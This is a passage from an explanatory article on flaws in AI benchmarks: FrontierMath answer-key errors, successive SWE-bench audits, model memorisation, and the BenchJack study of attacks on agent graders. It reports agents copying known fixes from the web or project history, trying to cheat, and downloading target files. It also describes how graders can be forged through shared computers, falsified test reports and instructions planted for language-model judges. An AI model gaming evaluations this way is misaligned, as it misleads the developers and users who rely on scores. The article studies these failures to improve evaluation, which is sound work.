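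The arrangement also kept critics from checking most of the problems, a drawback that got less attention at the time. Volunteers could check Humanity's Last Exam question by question because most of it was public. Secrecy kept FrontierMath's problems out of other companies' training data, but it also meant that volunteers could check only a handful, and Epoch wasn't free to send them the rest.

### From one in twenty to 42%

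Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch then commissioned second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20, a rate that Besiroglu and colleagues compared to ImageNet's. By October 2025, Epoch gave its original estimate as 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025).

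On 11 May 2026 Epoch added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were right. People then went through the problems thoroughly, and Epoch released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
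| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Corrected or removed, as a share of version 1 | 43% | 38% | 42% |

In its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch called the errors "small but critical". For example, a condition missing from the problem statement might change the answer. Most problems needed only a repair, so the mathematicians' work wasn't wasted. But the 2024 estimate had been far too low, even though Epoch had paid for a second opinion on a random sample, which is what critics usually ask for.

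The difficulty of FrontierMath's problems may be enough to explain its errors. If a problem takes two days to solve, a reviewer will be tempted to follow the author's solution instead of working out a new one, and it is easy to miss a mistake in someone else's solution. The filter that affected Humanity's Last Exam probably isn't the cause, since Epoch's announcement doesn't mention discarding problems that models could solve.

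### Why the errors came to light so late

When models were weak, their wrong answers were little help in finding errors in the answer key. Suppose an exam has 100 problems, ten of them with a wrong official answer. A model that can solve 2% of the sound problems would disagree with the key about 98 times, so finding the ten errors would mean checking almost the whole exam. A model that can solve 90% of the sound problems would disagree about 19 times, and more than half of those disagreements would be errors in the key. The share was even higher in the physics audit, where 86 of the 98 disagreements involved faulty questions.

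FrontierMath's answers are large and hard to guess, which makes errors in its answer key easier to detect. If two models from different companies reach the same 12-digit number and the key gives a different one, the models almost certainly didn't agree by chance. They might still share a mistaken assumption, so a person has to decide whether the key is wrong.

Until someone checks it, a problem with an error looks the same as a very hard one. In October 2025 Epoch collected every run it had of every model and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It ran GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. From trends like these, Epoch estimated that the models of the time would solve at most 70% of the problems, however many times they were run. It assumed that another 10% of all the problems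 contained errors, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models.

That conclusion looks doubtful because 43% of those problems had faults. Many of the problems that no model could solve may have had answers that no correct solution would match. The faulty problems and the unsolved ones can't be identical groups, though. Models had solved 57% of the problems and the estimated ceiling was higher still, so some faulty problems must have been solvable as intended. Still, Epoch's own mistakes accounted for at least part of what it measured as the models' limits.

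### Saturated three months after the repair

All the models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI reports that their ranking stayed much the same. This fits Hardt's view that rankings stay reliable despite faults that ruin absolute scores. The errors mattered little to people who only compared models, but anyone who used the original scores to judge how much research mathematics AI could do would have underestimated it, and been falsely reassured if they were worried about rapid progress.

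Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version of FrontierMath in its first week, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In the spring, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% and 38% on the old version. Because both the model and the test changed, these scores don't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from corrections to the test.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. This corresponds to 40 out of 41 problems, since two of the 43 are public and don't count towards the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the figure to 98% and claims that the model "saturates" the test. The claim is fair, since only one scored problem is left to solve.

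The repair therefore gave Epoch an accurate test for about three months. It may even have made the test saturate sooner. Nineteen of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 needed correcting or removing. If each of those errors changed the answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62% on the old version. Astra would have scored about the same, and the test would have seemed far from saturated, even though the only way to score higher was to reproduce the errors.

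The corrected test showed that the best model had reached the top, which the old test would have hidden, but it can no longer rank the models that come next. To provide harder problems, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026. It is a set of 68 unsolved problems for which a model must supply a full proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Unsolved problems have no official answers that could be wrong, but somebody still has to translate each problem's statement into Lean. If the translation is faulty, the computer will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Fifty of the translations come from an existing Google project. Epoch had AI write the other 18 and warns that they may contain errors.

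## Three rounds of repair: SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A computer can also check ordinary program code without an official answer, by running it. SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, relies on this. The first version appeared in 2023. SWE-bench Verified followed in 2024 and SWE-bench Pro in 2025, each meant to correct the faults of the version before it. OpenAI helped build Verified and later recommended Pro, but has since given up on both.

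### From a bug report to a hidden test

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer who resolves the issue submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests to show that the fix works. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the changes into the code.

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. A pull request became a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

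The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests or the original fix, known as the gold patch. When the agent finishes editing, the grader runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the problem is gone, and the pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works. The agent has to pass all of them.

The average project had 438,000 lines of code, of which the gold patch changed about 33. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks.

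The tests are the weak point. Programmers wrote them to check one particular fix and had no reason to think about other ways to solve the problem. The tests can therefore reject correct code that solves it differently, or accept wrong code because they weren't designed to catch other people's mistakes. About 60% of the tasks had only one fail-to-pass test.

### The 2024 review leaves 500 tasks

OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and it wanted to use SWE-bench to measure how well models could work on their own. A test that underestimates models is a poor choice for that purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a setting called `copy` did nothing. The developers decided to retire the setting in a discussion that the agent can't see. The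 hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they settled on, so an agent that made the setting work would fail.

Ninety-three Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, three to a task. They rated how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, on a scale from 0 to 3. A rating of 2 or more from any reviewer removed the task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Altogether the review removed 68.3%, leaving about 540, from which OpenAI and the original team picked the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified.

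OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Some of the rise came from a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. At this point the critics had clearly improved the benchmark.

The repairs had also made the benchmark easier to saturate. Developers estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take more than an hour. Every task still came from public code, so OpenAI warned that models trained on web text had probably seen some of the answers.

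### A function name that the issue never mentions

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged. The reviewers found flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

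| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the code that don't matter | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One of the flawed tasks concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Python programmers can note what type of value a variable should hold, and a user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams left these notes out. The user wanted to see something like `a : String`. The programmer who originally fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name even though the issue never mentions it.

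Suppose an agent solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, and the diagrams come out as the user asked. When the grader opens the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error, so the agent fails before any test checks the diagrams.

A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the opposite problem. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

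OpenAI didn't calculate the maximum score its audit implied, but if nobody can pass the 82 flawed tasks, it is 418 of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% would then be less than three points below the maximum, making the benchmark nearly saturated even though the record was about 19 points below 100%.

Eighty-two flawed tasks got past a review in which one objection out of three was enough to remove a task. The original benchmark had so many flawed tasks that even a very good filter would have left many of them in. The 2024 review removed about 1,160 tasks and kept 540. If those 540 had flaws at the same rate as the final 500, about 88 of them were flawed. Even if every removal was justified, the reviewers caught at most 93% of the flawed tasks, and about one in six of the tasks they kept was still flawed.

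### What the models remembered

Models could score above the 83.6% ceiling, because they can pass some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those 31 passes are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, slightly more than the record had risen in six months.

One of the 31 shows how this can happen. The tests for a task from Django, a framework for building websites, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning stated that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and its solution included one. A model working only from the description would have had to guess. On tasks like this, strict tests and contamination make each other worse, because models meet unstated requirements mainly when their training data included the answer.

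To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had one model interrogate others about every task in the benchmark:

1. GPT-5 received a task's identification number, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. It could change its approach after each answer, and could also write the opening words of the other model's reply.
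3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out, from "none" to "strong".
4. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

People then reviewed the "strong" examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, wrote the fix with the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

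This is convincing proof of exposure, but OpenAI published examples rather than a count of contaminated tasks, so nobody can use the result to correct a model's score. A model may also remember a fix it could have written anyway. Jimenez and colleagues had compared models' performance on tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models, which they took as a good sign. But at the time, the models solved so few tasks that memorisation would have been hard to detect.

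### Faults that an audit of failures can't find

OpenAI's engineers audited only tasks that o3 often failed. A model usually passes a task whose tests accept wrong code, so most tasks with this flaw would have been among the 362 that OpenAI left out.

Correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate. In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks, 50 have tests that are too strict to pass, another 50 have tests that accept almost anything, and the other 400 are sound. A model solves 240 of the sound tasks, or 60%. It fails all the strict ones and passes all the lenient ones, so its published score is 290 out of 500, or 58%.

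An auditor now checks the model's 210 failures, which include all 50 strict tasks and none of the lenient ones. After removing the strict tasks, the auditor reports 290 out of 450, or 64%. The model's real success rate is still 60%, so the first score was closer, because the two kinds of error had nearly cancelled out and the audit removed only one of them.

Lenient tests have let incorrect solutions pass in practice. *SWE-ABS* used stricter grading to catch such solutions, and this reordered all of the top 30 agents.

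OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still publishes results on 484 of the tasks.

### SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had already tried to fix most of these problems at Scale AI. They wanted larger tasks, and they excluded changes of fewer than ten lines. The average gold patch in Pro changes 107 lines in four files. They also divided the benchmark into three sets:

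| Set | Tasks | Where the code came from | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI only, for checking overfitting later |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 projects from start-ups | Scale AI only, with scores published |

SWE-bench Pro's creators tried to limit contamination by choosing open-source projects under copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement went further and described it as code "that models haven't been trained on", which a licence can't guarantee. But when OpenAI interrogated models about Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete gold patch.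 Pro had been public for only five months, which may also have helped.

To avoid failures like the one over `get_annotation`, people wrote additions to the tasks: a list of requirements describing what the tests expect and, where necessary, an interface section giving the names and locations of new functions. In one task, the agent must make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up missing book details in Google Books. The requirements for this task include a function called `stage_from_google_books` and the name of the file that should contain it.

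With these additions, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks, compared with 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%, compared with 8.2%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the additions prevent the tests from rejecting valid solutions. That is probably true, but a detailed list of requirements also settles some decisions the programmer would otherwise have to make, so some of the gain may have come from easier tasks. Roughly two thirds of GPT-5's passes disappeared without the extra text, so any detail the writers left out could make a model fail the task.

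Some SWE-bench Pro instructions leave out details that the hidden tests require. In one task, the tests import a function called `parseRpmQfLine`, a name missing from the agent's instructions. An agent that put the same logic directly into the surrounding code failed. Scale AI had built a harder benchmark from the same kind of source material, and it still used the original programmers' tests to judge correctness.

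### A warning the next day

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, mainly because Pro was less contaminated. It hadn't yet audited Pro's tasks the way it had just audited Verified's.

A day later, a critic posted an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks on an online forum and pleaded with people not to switch to Pro. The critic agreed that Verified was broken but considered Pro much worse. The most common fault was overly lenient tests, which OpenAI's audit of Verified was least able to find.

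In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, the agent must let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. The critic suspected that Scale AI had accepted any change that edited a test file, even if it added no real test.

Another task requires the wrong answer. The developers of a program called Flipt had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark uses their tests from before the fix. The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the comparison should return "true". The test accepts only "false", so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

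The critic also complained that many lists of requirements include details of the original fix that no test checks. A commenter then reported an audit of the whole set, in which 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the descriptions were ambiguous or the tests too narrow. The commenter had told the benchmark's maintainers and said they had not replied.

Individuals carried out both audits, and the first relied on Claude to analyse the tasks, so the percentages warrant some caution. The examples are much easier to check, since anyone can read the Flipt test and see that it is wrong.

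That spring, the company Datacurve checked for errors in the tests of SWE-bench Pro and its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the solutions it judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong. (Datacurve's own page gives 25% and 8%.) For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%.

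Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and the judge could have made mistakes. The 900 attempts also covered only 30 tasks, so they could reveal faults in only those 30. If Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions from every model, a model that solved every task would score 76%. The best reported score later reached 80.3%, so either the true rate is lower for the best models or they passed some tasks without solving them.

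### Looking up the fix

An agent working on SWE-bench Pro can look up the answer, which a model answering exam questions usually can't do. The bug it is supposed to fix has already been fixed, and the corrected code is on the internet. Sometimes the code is also on the agent's own computer, because Git, the tool programmers use to track changes, stores a project's whole history, including changes made after the point where the task begins.

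When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted Pro for its public dashboard, it noticed agents exploiting both routes. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS hid the project history and blocked access to GitHub, and warns that stronger models might find other routes. The original SWE-bench had leaked in the same way. A member of the SWE-bench team explained that their code for hiding later changes had missed some, and that only recent models seemed to take advantage of this.

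Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An auditing program read the logs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting on all 731 public tasks, without access to which attempts had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Opus had found the fix on the web and copied it almost exactly in 57% of all attempts, and had searched the project's history in 9%.

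Jain then ran the benchmark again with the history removed and the internet closed except for downloads of standard software packages.

| Model | Open access | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so the leak had become more damaging as models improved. The 63% figure means Opus 4.8 retrieved the answer for about 400 of its 637 passes, but its total fell by only about 103 when the environment was sealed. It could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those 400 tasks without looking up the answer.

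The leak also affected model rankings. Jain ran 18 combinations of model and setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Opus 4.6 at its highest setting ranked 15th with open access and eighth in the sealed version, while Composer fell from ninth to last. GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Cursor promotes a private benchmark and gains from distrust of public ones, but the study is more believable because it showed the largest drop on Pro for Cursor's own product.

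Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, responded to the same problem in mid-June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, it replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions from project histories. OpenAI's Codex tool with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the Pro component. After the replacement, its index score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Some of that rise must reflect the different content of DeepSWE, but it is consistent with Jain's finding that GPT models gained less from looking up answers.

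### OpenAI takes back its recommendation

In July OpenAI published its own audit of Pro's public set, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time OpenAI looked for wrong solutions that passed as well as correct ones that failed. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, based on each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it.

Two reviews of the 286 tasks followed. In one, AI agents checked each task several times, running the tests and searching the project for clues that might settle an apparent ambiguity, and a researcher made the final decision. This put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers studied each task and were supposed to form their own view before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public set was broken and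 withdrew its recommendation.

Three of the four kinds of fault were much the same as in Verified: overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, and misleading instructions. The Decoder reports that in one task from Open Library, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two. The fourth kind, tests that check too little, was new to OpenAI's audits but had appeared in the February forum post. The engineers judged it to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

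The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. This support is limited because both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had already flagged, so they could not show how many faults it had missed in the other 445. OpenAI also does not describe mixing in unflagged tasks to check whether the engineers would call those broken too. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict for any of the 286 flagged tasks. The filter may have been excellent, or the engineers may have found faults because they expected to.

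OpenAI blamed the source of the tasks. Programmers had written the issues and tests to collaborate, often after long discussions, and had never intended them as self-contained exam questions. This was already true in 2023. Each review had removed bad examples or added explanations, but none had replaced the tests.

### How models passed broken tasks

OpenAI says that the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure exaggerates the rise because it comes from runs in which Deng and colleagues capped computing at $2 per task. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% under that cap and 41.8% in their paper's main results.

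If the audit is right about the broken tasks, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. Its score means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, that minimum rises to 105.

The table extends this arithmetic to Jain's results. All the figures are minimums calculated from the published scores, and neither OpenAI nor Cursor reported them.

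| Result on the 731 public tasks | Passes | Least number on broken tasks, if 200 are broken | If 249 are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score that OpenAI cites, 80.3% | 587 | 56 | 105 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with open access, 87.1% | 637 | 106 | 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 sealed, 73.0% | about 534 | about 3 | about 52 |

Lenient tests explain part of this. A task that accepts incomplete work is broken in a way that makes it easier to pass. The agents' 4.1% is about 30 such tasks, and the engineers' 9.4% is about 69. Subtracting these from the minimums of 56 and 105 still leaves at least 26 passes by the agents' figures, or 36 by the engineers', on tasks with other faults. Those tasks should have been difficult or impossible to pass honestly.

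Retrieval could account for those. After Jain blocked access to the web and the project history, the minimum for Opus dropped to about 3 or 52, and lenient tests alone could explain either number. This doesn't prove that retrieval was the cause in the 80.3% run, because OpenAI doesn't say how much access that model had. The minimums also assume that a model passed every sound task. If it failed some, it must have passed more of the broken ones.

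Memorisation is harder to separate out because sealing the environment doesn't erase what a model learned in training. The 73.0% may therefore include some fixes that Opus remembered. OpenAI's interrogation of models in February suggested that memorisation was less common on Pro than on Verified, but those models were older.

The reviewers may also have flagged too many tasks. An unfair task can still be solvable, because a good programmer can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires from how the rest of the project is written. If 56 of the 200 tasks were like that, that alone would explain the score. The agents' review was designed to allow for such clues and still counted 200. The engineers' larger count seems more likely to include tasks that were merely awkward.

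All four causes probably contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each one did. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing which tasks it judged broken, which models passed them, and what those models had looked up.

### What developers use now

OpenAI named no successor to SWE-bench Pro, but it asked for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models. Datacurve had already built DeepSWE this way. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks with no published solutions. Its hand-written graders check what a program does rather than how its code is structured, and agents have no internet access.

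DeepSWE didn't last long in its new role either. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the company replaced it in October 2026, after four months. The index has had three parts since November:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | How the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (132 tasks) | Changes real open-source software | Tests, plus a language model applying a checklist |
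| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66 tasks) | Technical work through typed commands, from security to scientific computing | Tests, with a second check for cheating |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA (124 tasks) | Traces code and explains how it behaves | A language model applying a checklist |

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, rather than whether the change passes tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* cites experiments by METR, which measures AI capabilities. In those experiments, models with high scores on the older benchmarks often wrote code that maintainers would have rejected. By that standard, even a perfectly repaired SWE-bench would have overstated how useful the models were.

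The tasks in FrontierCode-AA 2.0 are secret, but they come from public projects and agents have internet access, so an agent can look up the original fix. The graders leave the fix accessible and check whether the agent copied it. A scanner searches each log for visits to the original pull request, a language model reviews the doubtful cases, and an attempt that copied the fix scores zero. This lets agents work more as they would in an ordinary job, but it also makes the score depend on how well the checks recognise copying.

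Other new benchmarks also use critics before release. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, each so long that an average attempt uses 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Its makers checked the tests and the working environment for shortcuts before release, but agents still tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts. The leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found the same problem on other newer tests. On another part of SWE Atlas, for example, an agent downloaded the exact file it was supposed to write. The original SWE-bench team is also working on other kinds of test. Its website lists CodeClash, which gives models a goal instead of a task, and ProgramBench, which asks them to build software from scratch.

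Pro is still in use. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a scientific model, includes a Pro score, and the model's developers altered the test environment so that agents couldn't read the answers in the project history. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) discusses a paper of the same name by Zheng and colleagues, which proposes a repair of Pro and identifies four ways in which agents avoid the intended work. Vaughan puts the leading models on Pro between 49% and 79% in mid-2026, close enough that companies were choosing products on differences of a few points. Changing the harness can matter more than those differences. CAIS scored GPT-5.4 at 50.5% with its own simple setup and 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%.

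## Automated attacks on graders: BenchJack's audit of ten agent benchmarks

Besides looking up a known fix, an agent can get a passing grade without fixing anything, by interfering with the program that grades it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a program they built at the University of California, Berkeley, to search benchmarks for this kind of weakness. In May 2026 they reported that it could get nearly full marks on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

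### Full marks for an unrepaired program

Suppose an agent has to repair a program on a computer. When the agent finishes, the grader runs ten tests on the same computer and reads a report of how many passed. The agent controlled that computer until then, so it could have changed the testing software to report ten passes regardless of the results. The grader would then give full marks for a program that is still broken.

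Moving the grader to a second computer helps only if the grader also stops relying on reports from the first computer, since a false report would otherwise work just as well as before.

Wang and colleagues collected known cases of reward hacking and sorted the flaws that caused them into eight classes. The last column of the table shows how many of the ten benchmarks had each class of flaw as a main weakness, and four benchmarks had two main weaknesses.

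| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent and the grader share a computer, or even a running program | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get hold of the reference solution | 2 |
| Agent's text run as code | The grader executes something the agent wrote | 2 |
| Planted instructions | A language model acting as grader may obey instructions hidden in an answer | 0 |
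| Loose matching | A reply that lists many possible answers passes because it contains the right one | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A crash or a skipped check doesn't count as a failure | 1 |
| Reliance on the agent's output | The grader accepts results that the agent could have written itself | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights | 0 |

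### How BenchJack searches

BenchJack directs an AI coding agent, Claude Code in these experiments, through three stages. First, the agent reads the benchmark's code and maps how scoring works, including every point where a tested model's output reaches the grader. It then checks this map against the eight classes, with help from ordinary programs that scan code for known danger signs. Finally, it builds and runs an attack to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks.

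The attack has to start the benchmark in the official way and can't alter it beforehand. It may use only the information and actions available to a tested model. Without these rules, a high score would mean very little, since anyone who runs a benchmark can edit the results.

BenchJack's attacks succeeded on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and all 812 tasks of WebArena, which tests agents on websites. AgentBench was the only one of the ten benchmarks where the attack covered just part of the tasks, because they are so varied.

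BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, but this count is weaker evidence than the attacks, which ran and were awarded points by the official graders. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Dozens of single-task flaws hardly change a total score, while one flaw that affects every task lets an agent forge all of it. Wang and colleagues also note that some kinds of flaw can't be exploited on their own.

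### One round of patches

Wang and colleagues then had a second AI agent, also based on Claude Code, repair each benchmark. It could see the successful attack and the list of flaws. After its patches, almost none of the original attacks worked, which could have made all ten benchmarks look repaired.

Instead, they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions and let it look for new attacks:

| Benchmark | Tasks still open to attack | Share |
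|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 52 of 812 | 6% |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 | 8% |
| AgentBench | 135 of 903 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 | 23% |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 100% |

(The paper lists Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks in one place and 241 in another.)

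Only the first four benchmarks in the table improved by more than half. SkillsBench didn't improve, since the original and new attacks each succeeded on 79 tasks. Its patch recognised suspicious files by a superficial feature, which the new attack changed. Terminal-Bench's patch attached a secret code to the test output to show that it was genuine. But the agent still controlled the software that wrote the output, so forged results carried the code too.

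### Why some designs resist patching

On Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench and FrontierSWE, the agent has administrator rights on the computer where the grader later runs, so a patch only adds more software to a machine the agent controls. Wang and colleagues therefore describe such flaws as "design choices to be undone" rather than bugs. They found that the best predictor of whether patches held was whether the grader read material from a location the agent couldn't write to.

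The two versions of SWE-bench show the difference this makes. The patches for Pro moved the program that reads the results out of the agent's environment, cut off the network and made the shared working folder read-only. The patches for Verified mostly added checks inside the old design. After one round of patching, 23% of Pro was open to attack, compared with 80% of Verified. Of Pro's tasks, 171 of the 266 in Python could still be exploited, because the outside program still accepted messages that the tests printed inside the agent's environment. None of the 465 tasks in other languages could be.

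Keeping the answers out of the agent's reach isn't always enough. The patches did this for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning problems from Kaggle, a site that hosts public data competitions. The new attack still succeeded on 74 of 75 tasks because it could reconstruct the answers from public competition data. A full repair would need private test data that nobody can match to the public originals.

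### Three rounds on the four better designs

Wang and colleagues continued the cycle of attack and repair on WebArena, AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks on each benchmark were open to attack, and none were on WebArena or OSWorld. Those two were already below 10% after the first round.

A rate below 10% can still matter, since 9% of SWE-bench Pro would be 66 tasks.

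The rate also counts only unearned passes, so it falls if a patch makes a task impossible to pass. Some of the first-round patches seem to do this. On OSWorld, one patch gives an automatic zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the computer the agent controls. This stops agents from forging the answer, but it also fails agents that did the work. Another patch requires an agent to take at least three actions before declaring a task impossible, so an agent that recognises the problem immediately gets no credit. On SWE-bench Verified, the patched grader rejects any submission that changes certain configuration files, even though a legitimate fix may need to change them.

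A grader that fails every submission can't be exploited. A fair test of the patches would therefore also run known correct solutions through the new graders and count how many fail. This would take fairly little work for benchmarks that come with reference solutions.

### What "unhackable" means here

After the repairs, BenchJack, running on Claude Code, found no more ways to hack WebArena and OSWorld, which Wang and colleagues call "unhackable". The same program searched for flaws and decided when none were left, so any kind of flaw it always misses would survive every round. In Shirali and colleagues' theory of dynamic benchmarks, repeated rounds can stall for a similar reason, though their proof concerns a different kind of loop.

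In April, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that a Berkeley audit had scored 73% on OSWorld without solving tasks. A month later, BenchJack reached 100%. Unless the benchmark or the rules changed in between, the earlier audit missed ways to exploit more than a quarter of OSWorld.

It would be more useful to state how hard somebody tried to break the benchmark. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) suggests giving an agent instructions to cheat and a budget, such as $10,000. If the agent can't compromise the benchmark within that budget, and honest agents can solve the tasks for less, a good score probably reflects ability. The paper calls cost a coarse proxy for security. The test also needs repeating, because the same $10,000 buys a stronger attacker every year.

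They also recommend canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary appears in an agent's output, the agent has read something it shouldn't have. Canaries could reveal a break-in that no auditor foresaw, although an agent could still forge a result without reading one.

### A possible attack and a published score

BenchJack doesn't show that any published score is false. Wang and colleagues say that they haven't shown models using these attacks in normal runs, and that some of the attacks might be hard for a model to devise.

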